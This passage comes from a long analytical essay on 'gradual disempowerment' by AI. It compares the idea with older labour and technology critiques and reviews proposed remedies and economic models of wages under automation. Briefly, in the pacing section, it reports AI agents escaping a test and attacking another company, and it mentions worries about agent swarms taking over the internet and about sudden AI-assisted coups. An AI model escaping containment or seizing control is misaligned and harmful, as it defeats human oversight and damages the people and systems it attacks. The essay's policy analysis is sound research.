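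Duvenaud also told 80,000 Hours that a sudden takeover will most likely interrupt the gradual process. People would gradually lose touch with the state until machines did much of the military's work, and then a coup or some unfamiliar kind of cartel would quickly take power. The takeover would end the time available to strengthen institutions, perhaps long before AI had replaced everyone.

In its notice of the *Guardian* article, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* calls gradual disempowerment a "more immediate danger" than a rogue AI takeover. The phrase is the institute's, and it goes further than what Duvenaud told Wiblin. Duvenaud said that the standard work on sudden loss of control still needed much more investment in absolute terms, but that work on keeping a whole civilisation on course was even more neglected relative to its importance. He was comparing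 how neglected the two problems are, not how soon each danger will arrive.

Others see no sharp break from the present. In an online discussion of gradual disempowerment, one reader objected that the control people supposedly stand to lose is poorly defined. The reader argued that even now, a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy can't reliably make a particular company switch off a data centre, and that companies already ignore laws, which has had little to do with AI.

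Another commenter replied that the trend is much older than recent AI, counting every technology that processes information about people and helps turn money into influence. They leaned towards a "continuation" view, in contrast to Duvenaud's emphasis on what changes once people are redundant. A further reply was that the trend is at most a couple of decades old and limited to a few Western countries. The exchange ended in rough agreement, with algorithmic trading and marketing as possible early examples. Someone else doubted the premise, arguing that an American supermajority that really cared could get a law passed. Nobody in the exchange measured influence, so it is hard to say when the decline began or whether there has been one.

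About a year after the paper appeared, one of its co-authors published a list of ten ways to think about gradual disempowerment, which rest on very different assumptions about AI. One treats the process as evolution, on the assumption that AI becomes much better than people at everything and that whoever hands over the most power then wins. Another starts from many AI companies' stated aim of automating all human labour, though that aim is much better evidence of what the companies intend than of what they will achieve. A third requires only that AI be so useful that people would delegate to it even while distrusting it, as a police chief might keep a reckless but brilliant detective.

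The version on the list that requires the least capable AI is about standardisation. A company gives its customer-service staff a script, which makes their work cheap and consistent and leaves them less to decide. Managers can then measure the work and adjust it to improve the numbers, but the numbers never capture everything that matters to the staff or the customers. Meanwhile, companies with money can pay for large persuasion campaigns, use the results to gain political power, and use that power to make more money. The co-author wrote that this can happen "even with stupid AI", and had worried about it before first hearing, in 2012, of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. It may already be happening through advertising, corporate media and money in politics.

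The co-author admitted that this makes it unclear how far back to go. The admission makes it harder to present the problem as new, because Ellul could have written most of the passage about scripts and metrics. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further. It doubts that civilisation is still organised around human flourishing at all and suggests that the decline may have begun long before AI. That contradicts the first of the six claims, that large social systems broadly serve people now. The post fairly asks how anyone would measure whether they do, but the decline it suggests is just as hard to measure.

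Researchers could test the two views more easily if they had such a measure. On the continuation view, people should already have lost influence where companies and governments rely heavily on information technology, even if nearly everyone has a job. On Duvenaud's view, people should keep most of their influence as long as employers and states need them, and then it should fall steeply. Evidence of an early decline would support the continuation view without ruling out a steeper fall later, and Duvenaud thinks the process has already begun in a few small ways. The steep fall has no precedent because, as the authors point out in their summary, nobody has ever seen a society whose institutions did not depend on people's work. History therefore offers the least evidence on the part of the argument that most needs an extent forecast.

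### Reasons to prepare now

In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* reported that, according to researchers, the time to prepare for gradual disempowerment is now. One researcher called it "a civilization-scale problem". Neither that quote, which is about the problem's size, nor the headline, which is about how hard it may be to stop, gives a date. The article opens with the new AI assistants that Meta, Google and OpenAI keep releasing, which show what companies already sell. Because reforms can take a long time, researchers could recommend preparing now whether they expected full replacement in five years or in forty.

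Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, give reasons that hold for either timetable. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, warn that no single change in the process appears catastrophic. Boudreaux makes the same point in *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), a RAND interview about the work. A government that waits for a warning before acting needs it by *T* − *L* − *R*. If research and reform take twenty years, the warning would have to come at least twenty years before people lost the power to change course, when the losses would probably still be small. A clear warning is unlikely that early in a process with no dramatic moment.

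The other reason is that recovery may become harder with time. Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to check whether they could go back to human decision-making, which requires people who still know how to make the decisions. Suppose a hospital lets software handle all its diagnoses. In the first year, it could return the job to its doctors within weeks. Twenty years later, after those doctors had retired, it would first have to train new ones, perhaps without anyone experienced to teach them. The lead time *L* would have grown from weeks to years. This can happen with software that does one narrow job, so the argument doesn't depend on a forecast of full replacement.

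### Who needs an early date

If AI could not replace most human work before 2100, Critch would have to withdraw the forecast of extinction in the 2030s, unless people could fatally cede control while still doing most of the work. Mowshowitz would have to drop the warning that only a few years remain, but could keep the argument about how hard coordination would be. The claim that forecasts supply the urgency therefore fits both writers well. It may fit Davidad less well, because the early loss of control Davidad describes depends on how soon AI can gain economic or psychological influence, and could come before robots replace physical workers.

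For Duvenaud, the news would allow more time to respond but leave the diagnosis unchanged. Learning that machines would never compete with people in every domain would weaken his argument much more, since governments would then still need at least some of their citizens. The 2025 paper's argument is similar. Its most extreme outcome depends on how far machines replace people, and its concern about regulators depends on how fast the change happens. The smaller losses of influence it describes could begin at any date, even if replacement is only partial.

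The co-author's account of scripts, metrics and political money would still hold after both pieces of news, but it is also the closest to older social theory. The critics' two complaints, that the diagnosis is old and that the urgency comes from forecasts, therefore tend to apply to different people. The complaint about forecasts applies mainly to Mowshowitz, who relies on early dates but describes a world that no longer needs human workers, which Marx and Polanyi did not describe. The complaint about age applies mainly to the co-author, whose standardisation argument would be familiar to readers of Ellul and would give them no new reason for urgency.

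## Do the two literatures recommend different actions?

Most of the remedies recommended in gradual-disempowerment research had already occurred to trade unionists or critics of technology, and hardly any of them depend on advanced AI arriving soon. If the remedies were new, it would matter much less that Ellul had described the problem first. The two literatures differ more over how long a remedy can last and whether people can safely depend on the state.

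### The remedies and their precedents

Kulveit and colleagues want to measure how much influence people have, limit the influence of AI, strengthen the influence of people and work out how to align a whole civilisation. Their main proposals have these precedents:

| Remedy | Nearest earlier equivalent | Forecast that the case needs |
|---|---|---|
| Measures of human influence | Labour statistics; the social accounts that the 1966 automation commission proposed | Neither |
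| Mandatory human oversight | Laws setting a minimum crew for American trains | Neither, but an extent forecast makes it temporary |
| Limits on AI ownership of assets | Medieval limits on Church land; caps on what corporations could own | Extent: AI must be able to run a business |
| Taxes on AI revenue | Robot taxes; the redistribution proposed in 1964 | Extent, if the tax must replace lost wages |
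| Cultural norms that favour human agency | Union labels and consumer boycotts | Neither |
| Faster and more representative democracy | The Chartists' demand for yearly elections | Timing for "faster", at least as a forecast of pace; neither for "more representative" |
| AI delegates that represent people | Shop stewards and union negotiators | Extent, for the paper's own reason |
| Intelligible law | The Levellers' demand for law in English | Neither |
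| "Ecosystem alignment" | Polanyi's markets under democratic control | Extent |

The measures Kulveit and colleagues propose would be useful on any forecast. They want statisticians to record AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital, and to track how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised. They would also use the complexity of new laws as a rough sign of whether people can still follow them. These figures would be more useful to someone who has no idea when machines will do everything than to someone certain it will happen by 2030.

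Limits on what AIs can own have a close precedent. From 1279, English kings restricted gifts of land to the Church, partly because lords collected dues when a landholder died, and the Church never died. An AI that owned a company would be a similar owner, since it need not die either. The limit matters only once AI can run a business, but people might still do most of the jobs in that business.

The paper recommends faster democracy so that legislatures can keep up with AI. This recommendation depends on how quickly AI develops, not on a particular date.

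AI delegates are the newest item on the list. A delegate would argue for a person's interests and keep up with machines that negotiate faster than people can. It might argue better than any shop steward, but a steward's power comes from members who can stop work. If employers no longer need those members' labour, they can ignore even an excellent argument. Delegates would therefore be most powerful under partial replacement, when they could help organise the workers employers still needed.

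Another proposal, to make institutions "more robust to human obsolescence", has no obvious precedent and depends more plainly than the others on an extent forecast. But it is a goal rather than a policy, and the paper doesn't explain how a parliament or a court would achieve it. "Ecosystem alignment" has the same weakness. It means keeping a civilisation of interacting people and machines in line with human values, and the authors say that fundamental research must come first. Polanyi also wanted to make a whole economy accountable to the people in it, but he could assume that it would still depend on them.

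### How long can red tape hold?

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve "mostly as stopgaps". Each limit means forgoing something valuable, and the more valuable it is, the more a company gains by evading the limit. A country that keeps its limits may also fall behind one that drops them. In a 2025 research agenda, co-author Raymond Douglas called red tape "basically doomed in the long term" but "pretty crucial in the short term".

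The reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Suppose a law requires banks to leave lending decisions to people. Let *v* be what a bank would gain each year by ignoring the law, *q* the chance that inspectors catch it and *F* the fine. A bank that cares only about money will obey as long as

*v* < *qF*.

With a one-in-five chance of detection and a fine of $100 million, the law deters evasion until evasion is worth $20 million a year. If AI keeps improving its lead over human lenders, *v* will eventually pass that limit. The legislature could respond by raising the fine, so the law is bound to fail only if the lead keeps growing and legislators stop caring enough to act. Neither condition includes a date. The first is about how far AI will surpass people, and the second is the paper's own claim about what happens to states that no longer depend on their citizens.

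Labour history has examples of both outcomes. When diesel locomotives replaced steam, firemen no longer had coal to shovel, but American rail unions kept them on the trains for decades. In 1963, a federal arbitration board let the railways drop most of them from freight and yard service. British limits on factory hours lasted much better, although many mill owners would have profited from longer days. The mills still needed their workers, who could report a breach, join a union and, later, vote. An office run entirely by software would have no workers with a reason to complain.

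Someone who expects partial replacement can therefore defend a law requiring human oversight as permanent, while Douglas can defend it only as a way to gain time for a more durable safeguard. This difference in advice comes from their forecasts of how far replacement will go. Legislators who accepted Douglas's view would need to start work on that safeguard while the oversight law was still effective.

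Douglas also asks what "positive and feasible" outcomes people should aim for over the next two to three years. The question doesn't require an early forecast, since a planner can set three-year goals for a fifty-year problem. But two to three years is very short for a problem about the future of civilisation, and focusing on that period makes most sense if you expect a lot to change within it.

Much of the rest of Douglas's agenda is historical research. It proposes studying how the printing press, the internet and recommendation algorithms shifted power, and why property rights have sometimes collapsed. One counterargument that Douglas thinks deserves a proper answer is that society mostly needs more democracy and perhaps less, or better, capitalism. Polanyi would have said roughly the same. Douglas's reservation about democracy is that institutions shape what people want, so people may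 vote for changes that hurt them. Marxists have made that complaint for more than a century under the name of ideology.

### Does redistribution only move the problem?

The sharpest disagreement with older remedies is about relying on the state, not about how fast AI advances. Most proposals for people who lose their wages have the state pay them, as the Ad Hoc Committee wanted in 1964. Kulveit and colleagues object that this makes the state responsible for ensuring that the economy serves people, just as its own reasons for serving them are weakening. The state also gains new power over them, since it can stop the payments.

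In an invented country with an output of 100, households earn 60 in wages, pay 20 in tax and receive 10 in benefits, which leaves them 50 to spend. Companies pay another 5 in tax. The state gets 80 per cent of its revenue from households, and households get 20 per cent of their spending money from the state. After automation, wages fall to 10. Households pay 2 in tax, companies pay 50, and the state hands out 42 in benefits. Households still have 50 to spend, so their living standards, as usually measured, have not fallen. But the state now gets only about 4 per cent of its revenue from households, and they get 84 per cent of their spending money from the state.

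These figures are the same whether the change takes five years or fifty, but they vary with how much work AI takes over. The objection therefore depends on a forecast of that amount. A partial loss of wages would produce a partial version of the problem.

The worry is older than computers. In *The Servile State* (1912), the writer Hilaire Belloc argued that social reform would give British workers security at the cost of their freedom. Samuel Gompers, who led the American Federation of Labor, opposed compulsory state health insurance in the following years, partly because he wanted workers to rely on their unions rather than on the government. Kulveit and colleagues are therefore taking one side in an old argument within labour politics. With AI, however, Gompers's alternative, a strong union, may stop being available.

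Alaska provides a small piece of evidence for the objection. The state has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016, with oil revenue down, the governor vetoed about half of the money, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Politicians have since set the payment year by year instead of following the old formula. The payment was easy to cut even though it was popular and Alaskans could vote. Pensions are evidence against the objection. Retired people in most democracies live largely on public money and do little paid work, yet governments cut their pensions at great political risk. This is because retired people vote in large numbers, and because the workers who support the state expect to retire themselves. Full replacement would remove the second protection, which weakens this evidence.

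Taken alone, the objection would also rule out other remedies. Kulveit and colleagues raise it against having the state regulate culture, because a state that decides what people may say is harder to hold to account, and against more democracy, because that leaves the state more exposed to harmful shifts in culture. If every remedy moves the burden somewhere, we should ask which institution can carry it best. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend taxing AI revenue and giving people some of the money. Refusing the money would not restore anyone's leverage, since a person without wages is in a worse position to resist without benefits than with them.

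A more cautious conclusion is that people need an income that the government can't easily withdraw. The Swedish trade-union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed one version in the 1970s. Each year, larger companies would issue new shares worth a fifth of their profits to funds that the unions controlled. Workers would gradually become owners with votes at shareholder meetings, instead of depending on state benefits. Parliament passed a much weaker scheme in 1983, and a new government abolished it in the early 1990s. In principle, ownership protected workers better than a benefit, but a government could still take it away.

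### A tax on AI use

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, give gradual disempowerment as a reason to act early. AI companies measure and bill the use of their models in tokens, which are fragments of text. A token tax would add a percentage to that bill, and the revenue would go to the government of the country where the customer is. A company therefore could not escape the tax by moving its data centres to a tax haven, and countries without AI companies of their own would get some of the revenue.

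Their starting point is a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood. The most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of national output, is

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)),

where *α* is the share of income that goes to capital and *ε* describes how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. The labour share in the United States has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, so *α* is about 0.4. If *ε* is 0.5, the maximum is then about 46 per cent of output. Raise *α* to 0.8, and it falls to 18 per cent. The government would need another source of money long before machines had replaced everyone.

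The older argument for robot taxes doesn't depend on forecasts. Many governments tax wages more heavily than equipment, so a company can save tax by replacing a person with a machine even when the machine is no better at the job. Legal scholars proposed correcting this in 2018, before chatbots were a concern. Irwin and colleagues list several such plans, including higher corporate taxes and a levy on companies that automate and lay people off. Their main addition is the practical suggestion that officials could audit tokens through the cloud companies that run the models.

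The case for haste is different. Irwin and colleagues want legislatures to pass the tax "preemptively before governments lose all incentives to do so". The law must therefore come before that loss, whatever year it happens. This fits awkwardly with the rest of their paper, which covers only a stage in which labour's share of income has fallen a long way but people are still the main consumers. They set aside complete replacement as something that happens only in the most extreme forecasts. A government at the earlier stage would still have some incentives to look after its citizens, and would lose all of them only at the stage the paper excludes.

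Governments also might not lose the incentive to tax AI, since a state whose wage taxes were disappearing would be desperate for a replacement. But it might lose the incentive to spend the money on its citizens, and a token tax doesn't help with that. The tax could even make things worse by giving the state the kind of income that makes oil states independent of their people. Irwin and colleagues use those states as a warning, but wrongly claim that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments provide their citizens with free schooling and health care but withhold political power, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

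A robot tax can also protect people's leverage by making it less profitable to replace them. The token tax's design works against this purpose, because Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and exempt AI that one business sells to another, so as not to discourage investment. A person who asked a chatbot for a recipe would pay the tax, but a company that bought AI to replace its accounts department apparently would not.

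To protect innovation, Irwin and colleagues suggest phasing the tax in only when AI profits or AI-driven growth become transformative. A legislature can still act early by passing a law now that takes effect later. But a future legislature could repeal the law before it applied, and by then the AI companies would be much richer. If a small tax started immediately, there would at least be officials who knew how to collect it and people who expected to benefit from it.

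The strongest reason to start soon is the long wait between proposal and law, only some of which depends on how capable AI becomes. Nobody can yet reliably check a company's token count from outside, so for now auditors would have to inspect the companies' systems directly, which the companies have commercial reasons to resist. The fallback, a standard charge for each type of model, also needs research. And the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its digital companies.

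### Keeping people useful

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) place much less trust in redistribution. Their title adapts the "resource curse", the tendency of states rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. They predict that companies and governments will likewise stop investing in ordinary people once AI does the work. They propose to avert AI catastrophes, diffuse AI widely and democratise institutions.

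In the second and most distinctive part, Drago and Laine want engineers to build tools that make people more productive instead of agents that replace them. They favour models that a small business can adapt to its own knowledge, and interfaces that keep a person directing the work. The aim is to preserve implicit alignment, whereas a guaranteed income is meant to compensate people for losing it.

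The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union tried something similar in the early 1980s. In a project called UTOPIA, it worked with researchers to design computer tools for newspaper typesetters, so that new technology would build on the workers' skill. What was happening to typesetters gave the union enough reason to act, whether or not machines would one day do every job. Winner's advice to influence a technology's design before money and habit fix it in place also supports the same policy whatever the forecast.

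Drago and Laine do rely on forecasts, but in an unusual way. They think AI will eventually be able to do everything people can, so they regard useful tools as a temporary protection. They also need that protection to last long enough to matter. Extrapolating from 2025 tests of software tasks, they estimated that it would be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability. They hoped to extend the time in which people were still useful, so that more of them could acquire wealth and political movements could form.

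A *later* date therefore makes this part of their programme more attractive. If replacement were two years away, engineers would have little time to build the tools and people little time to profit from them. AI progress has accelerated since Drago and Laine made their estimate, so there may be less time than they hoped. News of faster progress makes Mowshowitz more alarmed, but it gives legislators less reason to choose tools over, for instance, a public fund that owns shares in automated companies. Drago and Laine want governments to prepare such a fund too, in case many people can no longer earn a living.

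Drago and Laine also disagree with the older left about centralisation. Socialists have often wanted the state to own the most productive machinery. Drago and Laine think that a government which controlled both the economy and its most powerful technology would have no reason to give up either, and they cite the Soviet Union, where the state was supposed to wither away and did not. Anarchists made the same criticism of Marx in the 1870s, without any forecast about machines. Because of this concern about state power, Drago and Laine prefer defences against misuse, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, to restricting AI to one national project.

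Some of their policies don't depend on a forecast. They call for campaign-finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws and quicker courts, which even someone who thinks AI is a fad could support. They also want to ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. They admit that this sounds silly now, but they want the law to establish that people stay in charge before AI is good enough for companies to try handing these roles over to it.

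### Pacing the frontier

The proposals that attracted the most attention in 2026 were about slowing AI down. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints in full. The signatories asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wanted the option of a slowdown, though they did not yet ask for one, in case AI companies automate their own research and progress runs "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

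As part of that reasoning, the signatories say that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all would prefer to slow down together. Kulveit and colleagues explain the replacement of workers in much the same way.

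But the signatories fear AI systems that people can't control, whereas gradual disempowerment can happen with systems that do exactly what their owners want. None of those Mowshowitz quotes mentions wages or people's bargaining power. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI finds the work urgent because many experts think an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, is plausible within two years. That is a timing forecast about one kind of work, AI research, and it would be just as alarming if people in other jobs, such as nurses and builders, kept them.

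In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for coming to support a slowdown (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. The second was an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He listed "serious economic disruption" among AI's risks, but not as a reason he had changed his mind. He did say that a slower pace would give the public more time to deliberate, which would help with almost any problem.

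Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

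A law like this would leave most of gradual disempowerment unaddressed. During the 90 days, banks and ministries could keep replacing staff with models already on sale. Evaluators would check whether a model behaved safely, but a safe model can still replace workers. Amodei also wants to keep AI companies liable for damage, with responsibility "apportioned based on fault", a

 proposal that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But when thousands of firms lawfully replace their clerks and the clerks lose political influence as a result, a court would struggle to find anyone at fault. Pacing could still help indirectly by delaying full replacement and leaving more time for reforms that do address influence, though a delay of weeks or months helps little with a reform that takes fifteen years.

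Amodei's strongest argument about institutions is also about speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he compared legislatures to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. He wrote that in four years AI had gone from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at the leading companies. The older critics of technology rarely needed a claim about speed, because they were writing about harm already done.

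Critics in the older tradition ask who would set the pace of AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, and points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf wants regulation to change those incentives rather than letting the companies police themselves. This argument depends on neither a forecast date nor a belief in full replacement, since it would apply equally to a tobacco company.

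In a separate appeal that July, more than 200 economists and AI figures urged action on social and economic disruption, according to Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief*. Daron Acemoglu, an economist known for doubting large claims about AI and productivity, told Guggenheim that AI would probably displace 10 per cent of jobs within a decade. A forecast of partial replacement is evidently enough for some people to want a response now.

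The pacing campaign depends on human leverage in one respect, although its stated reasons concern control. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says rivals become much more interested in a practice after a few candidates do this. Rivals listen because good researchers are scarce, which is also why the 1,224 signatories have influence. They would lose much of that influence if AI took over the research.

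## Why might the last human tasks matter more than the rest?

AI researchers have influence because they are scarce, and other workers might keep some too if AI took over most tasks but left a few essential ones to humans. Economists who model automation have found that wages can depend almost entirely on those few tasks. If they are right, a society where AI does 90 per cent of human work would be very different from one where it does all of it, whatever dates forecasters give for each.

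### Machines that replace workers outright

Kulveit and colleagues take much of their economics from Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, study an extreme case that they call worker-replacing technological progress. In their model, output *Y* depends on capital *K* and on the sum of human labour *H* and machine labour *M*:

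*Y* = *F*(*K*, *H* + *M*).

Adding *H* and *M* means that an hour of machine labour is exactly as good as an hour of human labour. If the number of machine workers grows while other capital stays the same, wages fall and the owners of that capital gain.

In the longer run, investors also build more of the other capital. Suppose that output is the square root of the product of capital and labour, and that a country has 100 workers and 100 units of capital. It produces 100, and each worker earns 0.5. Adding 300 machine workers raises output to 200 but halves the wage to 0.25. Once capital has also quadrupled, output is 400 and the wage is back at 0.5. People earn what they did before, but their share of national income has fallen from 50 per cent to 12.5 per cent, and it will approach zero as more machine workers are added.

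Korinek and Stiglitz think this "would not be too bad for workers" if workers care only about their absolute income. Workers do worse if production needs land or another resource in fixed supply. Real wages then fall, and the owners of the resource collect the gains. In principle, the government could tax those owners and use the money to compensate everyone else. The tax would not discourage production, since taxing land does not reduce the amount of land.

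A footnote leaves the political issues outside the scope of the paper, and those are where gradual-disempowerment research starts.

The model works out what would follow if machines could replace workers completely, but it assumes that they can. Korinek and Stiglitz do expect AI to replace labour more than it assists it. In their slides for a February 2018 talk, *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2018), they attribute to "techno-optimists" the view that general AI will make human labour redundant, and comment that "this would change everything". Kulveit and colleagues cite the pair when they argue that AI differs in kind from earlier technology. To support that claim, they need a forecast from another source of how fully AI will be able to replace human workers.

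### Wages that rise and then collapse

A later model, from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), covers the period before full replacement. It divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a certain level of difficulty, which rises over time.

The results depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below one, tasks are complements, so a bakery with unlimited dough but a single oven can't sell much more bread. Tasks are substitutes when it is above one, and producers can largely replace whatever is scarce. Korinek and Suh assume that tasks are complements and use an elasticity of 0.5 in their simulations.

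Automation then pushes wages in two directions. Cheap machine work raises output and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also crowds all the workers into fewer tasks. Wages rise at first because the gain in output is larger, and fall later because of the crowding. Investment helps workers, since labour becomes scarcer relative to capital. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment, which Korinek and Suh simulate in four scenarios:

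| Scenario | What machines take over | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year | Rise for ever |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left over | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

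A collapse here means that a person earns no more than a machine doing the same work. The 20-year and 5-year figures are the ends of a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. The simulations take these figures as inputs, so the results are not evidence for them.

The last scenario makes it harder to separate the timing of automation from its extent, because wages collapse for several years even though machines never do every task. Investment can't keep up. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarizes the scenarios, also notes that wages may fall if automation is too fast, even if it is never complete. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values and an endless supply of harder tasks, wages keep rising in the long run only if machines take over less than about 18 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

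A wage recovery in year 9 might also come too late to protect political rights. If a government restricted strikes or voting while labour was cheap, higher wages would not automatically restore those rights. Someone could therefore have good reason to treat this research as urgent without expecting AI to replace all human labour, but they would need a forecast of very fast automation.

Scarce resources may also hold down wages. If a tenth of income goes to the owners of a scarce resource such as land or minerals, wages in Korinek and Suh's model peak after about 10 years, even in the business-as-usual scenario, and after 25 years people earn no more than machines.

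### A worked example

A stripped-down version of Korinek and Suh's model shows how much the last tasks can matter. It is an illustration, and none of its numbers are forecasts. Machines do a share *b* of all tasks and people do the rest. There are 1,000 units of capital per worker, and a unit of capital or labour makes one unit of any task assigned to it. If *s* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, labour's share of income is

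(1 − *b*)^(1/*s*) / [*b*^(1/*s*) × 1000^((*s* − 1)/*s*) + (1 − *b*)^(1/*s*)].

In the table, a wage of 1 is what a worker would earn if there were no machines at all.

| Tasks done by machines | Labour's share, *s* = 0.5 | Wage, *s* = 0.5 | Labour's share, *s* = 2 | Wage, *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 1.2 | 8.7% | 10 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 4.0 | 3.1% | 16 |
| 90% | 92.5% | 86 | 1.0% | 9.6 |
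| 97% | 49% | 266 | 0.6% | 5.4 |
| 99% | 9% | 86 | 0.3% | 3.2 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.1% | 1.0 |

When tasks are hard to substitute for one another (*s* = 0.5), people still receive 92.5 per cent of all income after machines take over nine-tenths of the tasks. Capital is so plentiful that an extra unit adds very little, while total output is limited by the few tasks that only people can do. Wages peak when machines do about 97 per cent of tasks. When machines do 99.9 per cent, wages have fallen back to their starting level, although the economy produces about a thousand times as much.

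The fall in wages would come with little warning. If machines took over 5 per cent of all tasks each year, wages would rise for more than 19 years and then lose nearly all of their gains in about seven months. To finish a fifteen-year reform before the fall, a government would have to start while wages were still rising, on the basis of a forecast.

When tasks are easy to substitute (*s* = 2), labour's share falls to 8.7 per cent once machines do a tenth of the work, because producers use more of whatever machines do cheaply. Full replacement lowers the share only slightly further, since it is already so low. Anyone who thinks the economy works like this can worry about labour's share even if they forecast only modest automation, although wages are ten times higher than they would be without machines.

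Automating the last human tasks is decisive only when tasks are hard to substitute for one another. An elasticity of substitution slightly below one isn't low enough, because at 0.9, labour's share of income has already fallen to about 16 per cent when machines do 90 per cent of tasks.

The example also makes the last tasks look fewer than they may be. Korinek and Suh show that, whatever the elasticity, people earn no more than machines once the share of tasks that machines can do passes

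*K* / (*K* + *L*),

where *K* is the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour. With 1,000 units of capital per worker, that is 99.9 per cent. Their simulations start with 4.6 units per worker, which gives 82 per cent. If investment didn't keep up, the tasks that mattered would then be the last fifth, not the last thousandth.

Everyone in the example also has a job in every row, because workers move freely into whatever tasks are left. Real workers can't always do this, and radiologists can't all become electricians. When Korinek and Suh model workers with different skills, a shrinking group of superstars may earn more and more while automation devalues the labour of most workers. A labour share of 92.5 per cent would be of little benefit to most people if a few specialists received nearly all of it.

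### Are tasks hard to substitute?

Most of the evidence suggests that tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. They start from estimates of how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole, which mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates include firms' ability to automate more tasks when wages rise, so the elasticity between tasks should be no higher. At 0.3, labour's share in the worked example is still 69 per cent when machines do 99 per cent of tasks. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, cited in Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, finds robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

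Computers are a useful test because they have become cheap and powerful faster than almost anything else. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses should be spending a growing share of their budgets on it. But Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American business income going to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. They also calculate that infinite productivity in cognitive tasks worth a third of the economy would raise total output by less than a fifth, because the rest of the economy would limit it.

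Direct evidence about AI is thinner. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, estimate an elasticity of about 0.89 between AI hardware and a combination of highly skilled labour and equipment, which makes them complements, but only just. AI's weight in production was only about 2.4 per cent, and the data on the stock of AI hardware end in 2024, before AI agents could do a day's work on their own. The estimate also covers broad categories of input, so it can't simply replace *s* in the worked example.

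Past estimates may understate how well people can avoid a scarce task if they have decades to adapt. Many middle-class households once employed servants. When servants became expensive, people bought washing machines, cooked simpler meals and opened their own front doors, and much of a butler's work disappeared without being automated.

Trammell raises a different doubt. Extra hammers used to be worth little without extra hands to hold them, which is why accumulating capital raised wages. Sufficiently advanced robots wouldn't need human hands, and nearly all income would eventually go to their owners. This is consistent with the low estimates, because in Korinek and Suh's model tasks are just as hard to substitute for one another after full automation, but machines can do all of them. The estimates are good evidence that the last human tasks would be valuable, but little evidence about whether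 any human tasks will remain.

Growth figures may not show in time whether some tasks will always need people. Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which machines eventually do everything with one in which 3 per cent of tasks always need people. Capital's share of income goes to 100 per cent in the first and to zero in the second. Yet if automation continues at its historical pace, growth looks the same in both for about 75 years. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth in the two futures diverges before 2060. In either case, finding out earlier requires studying what AI can do, task by task.

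### Which tasks are left

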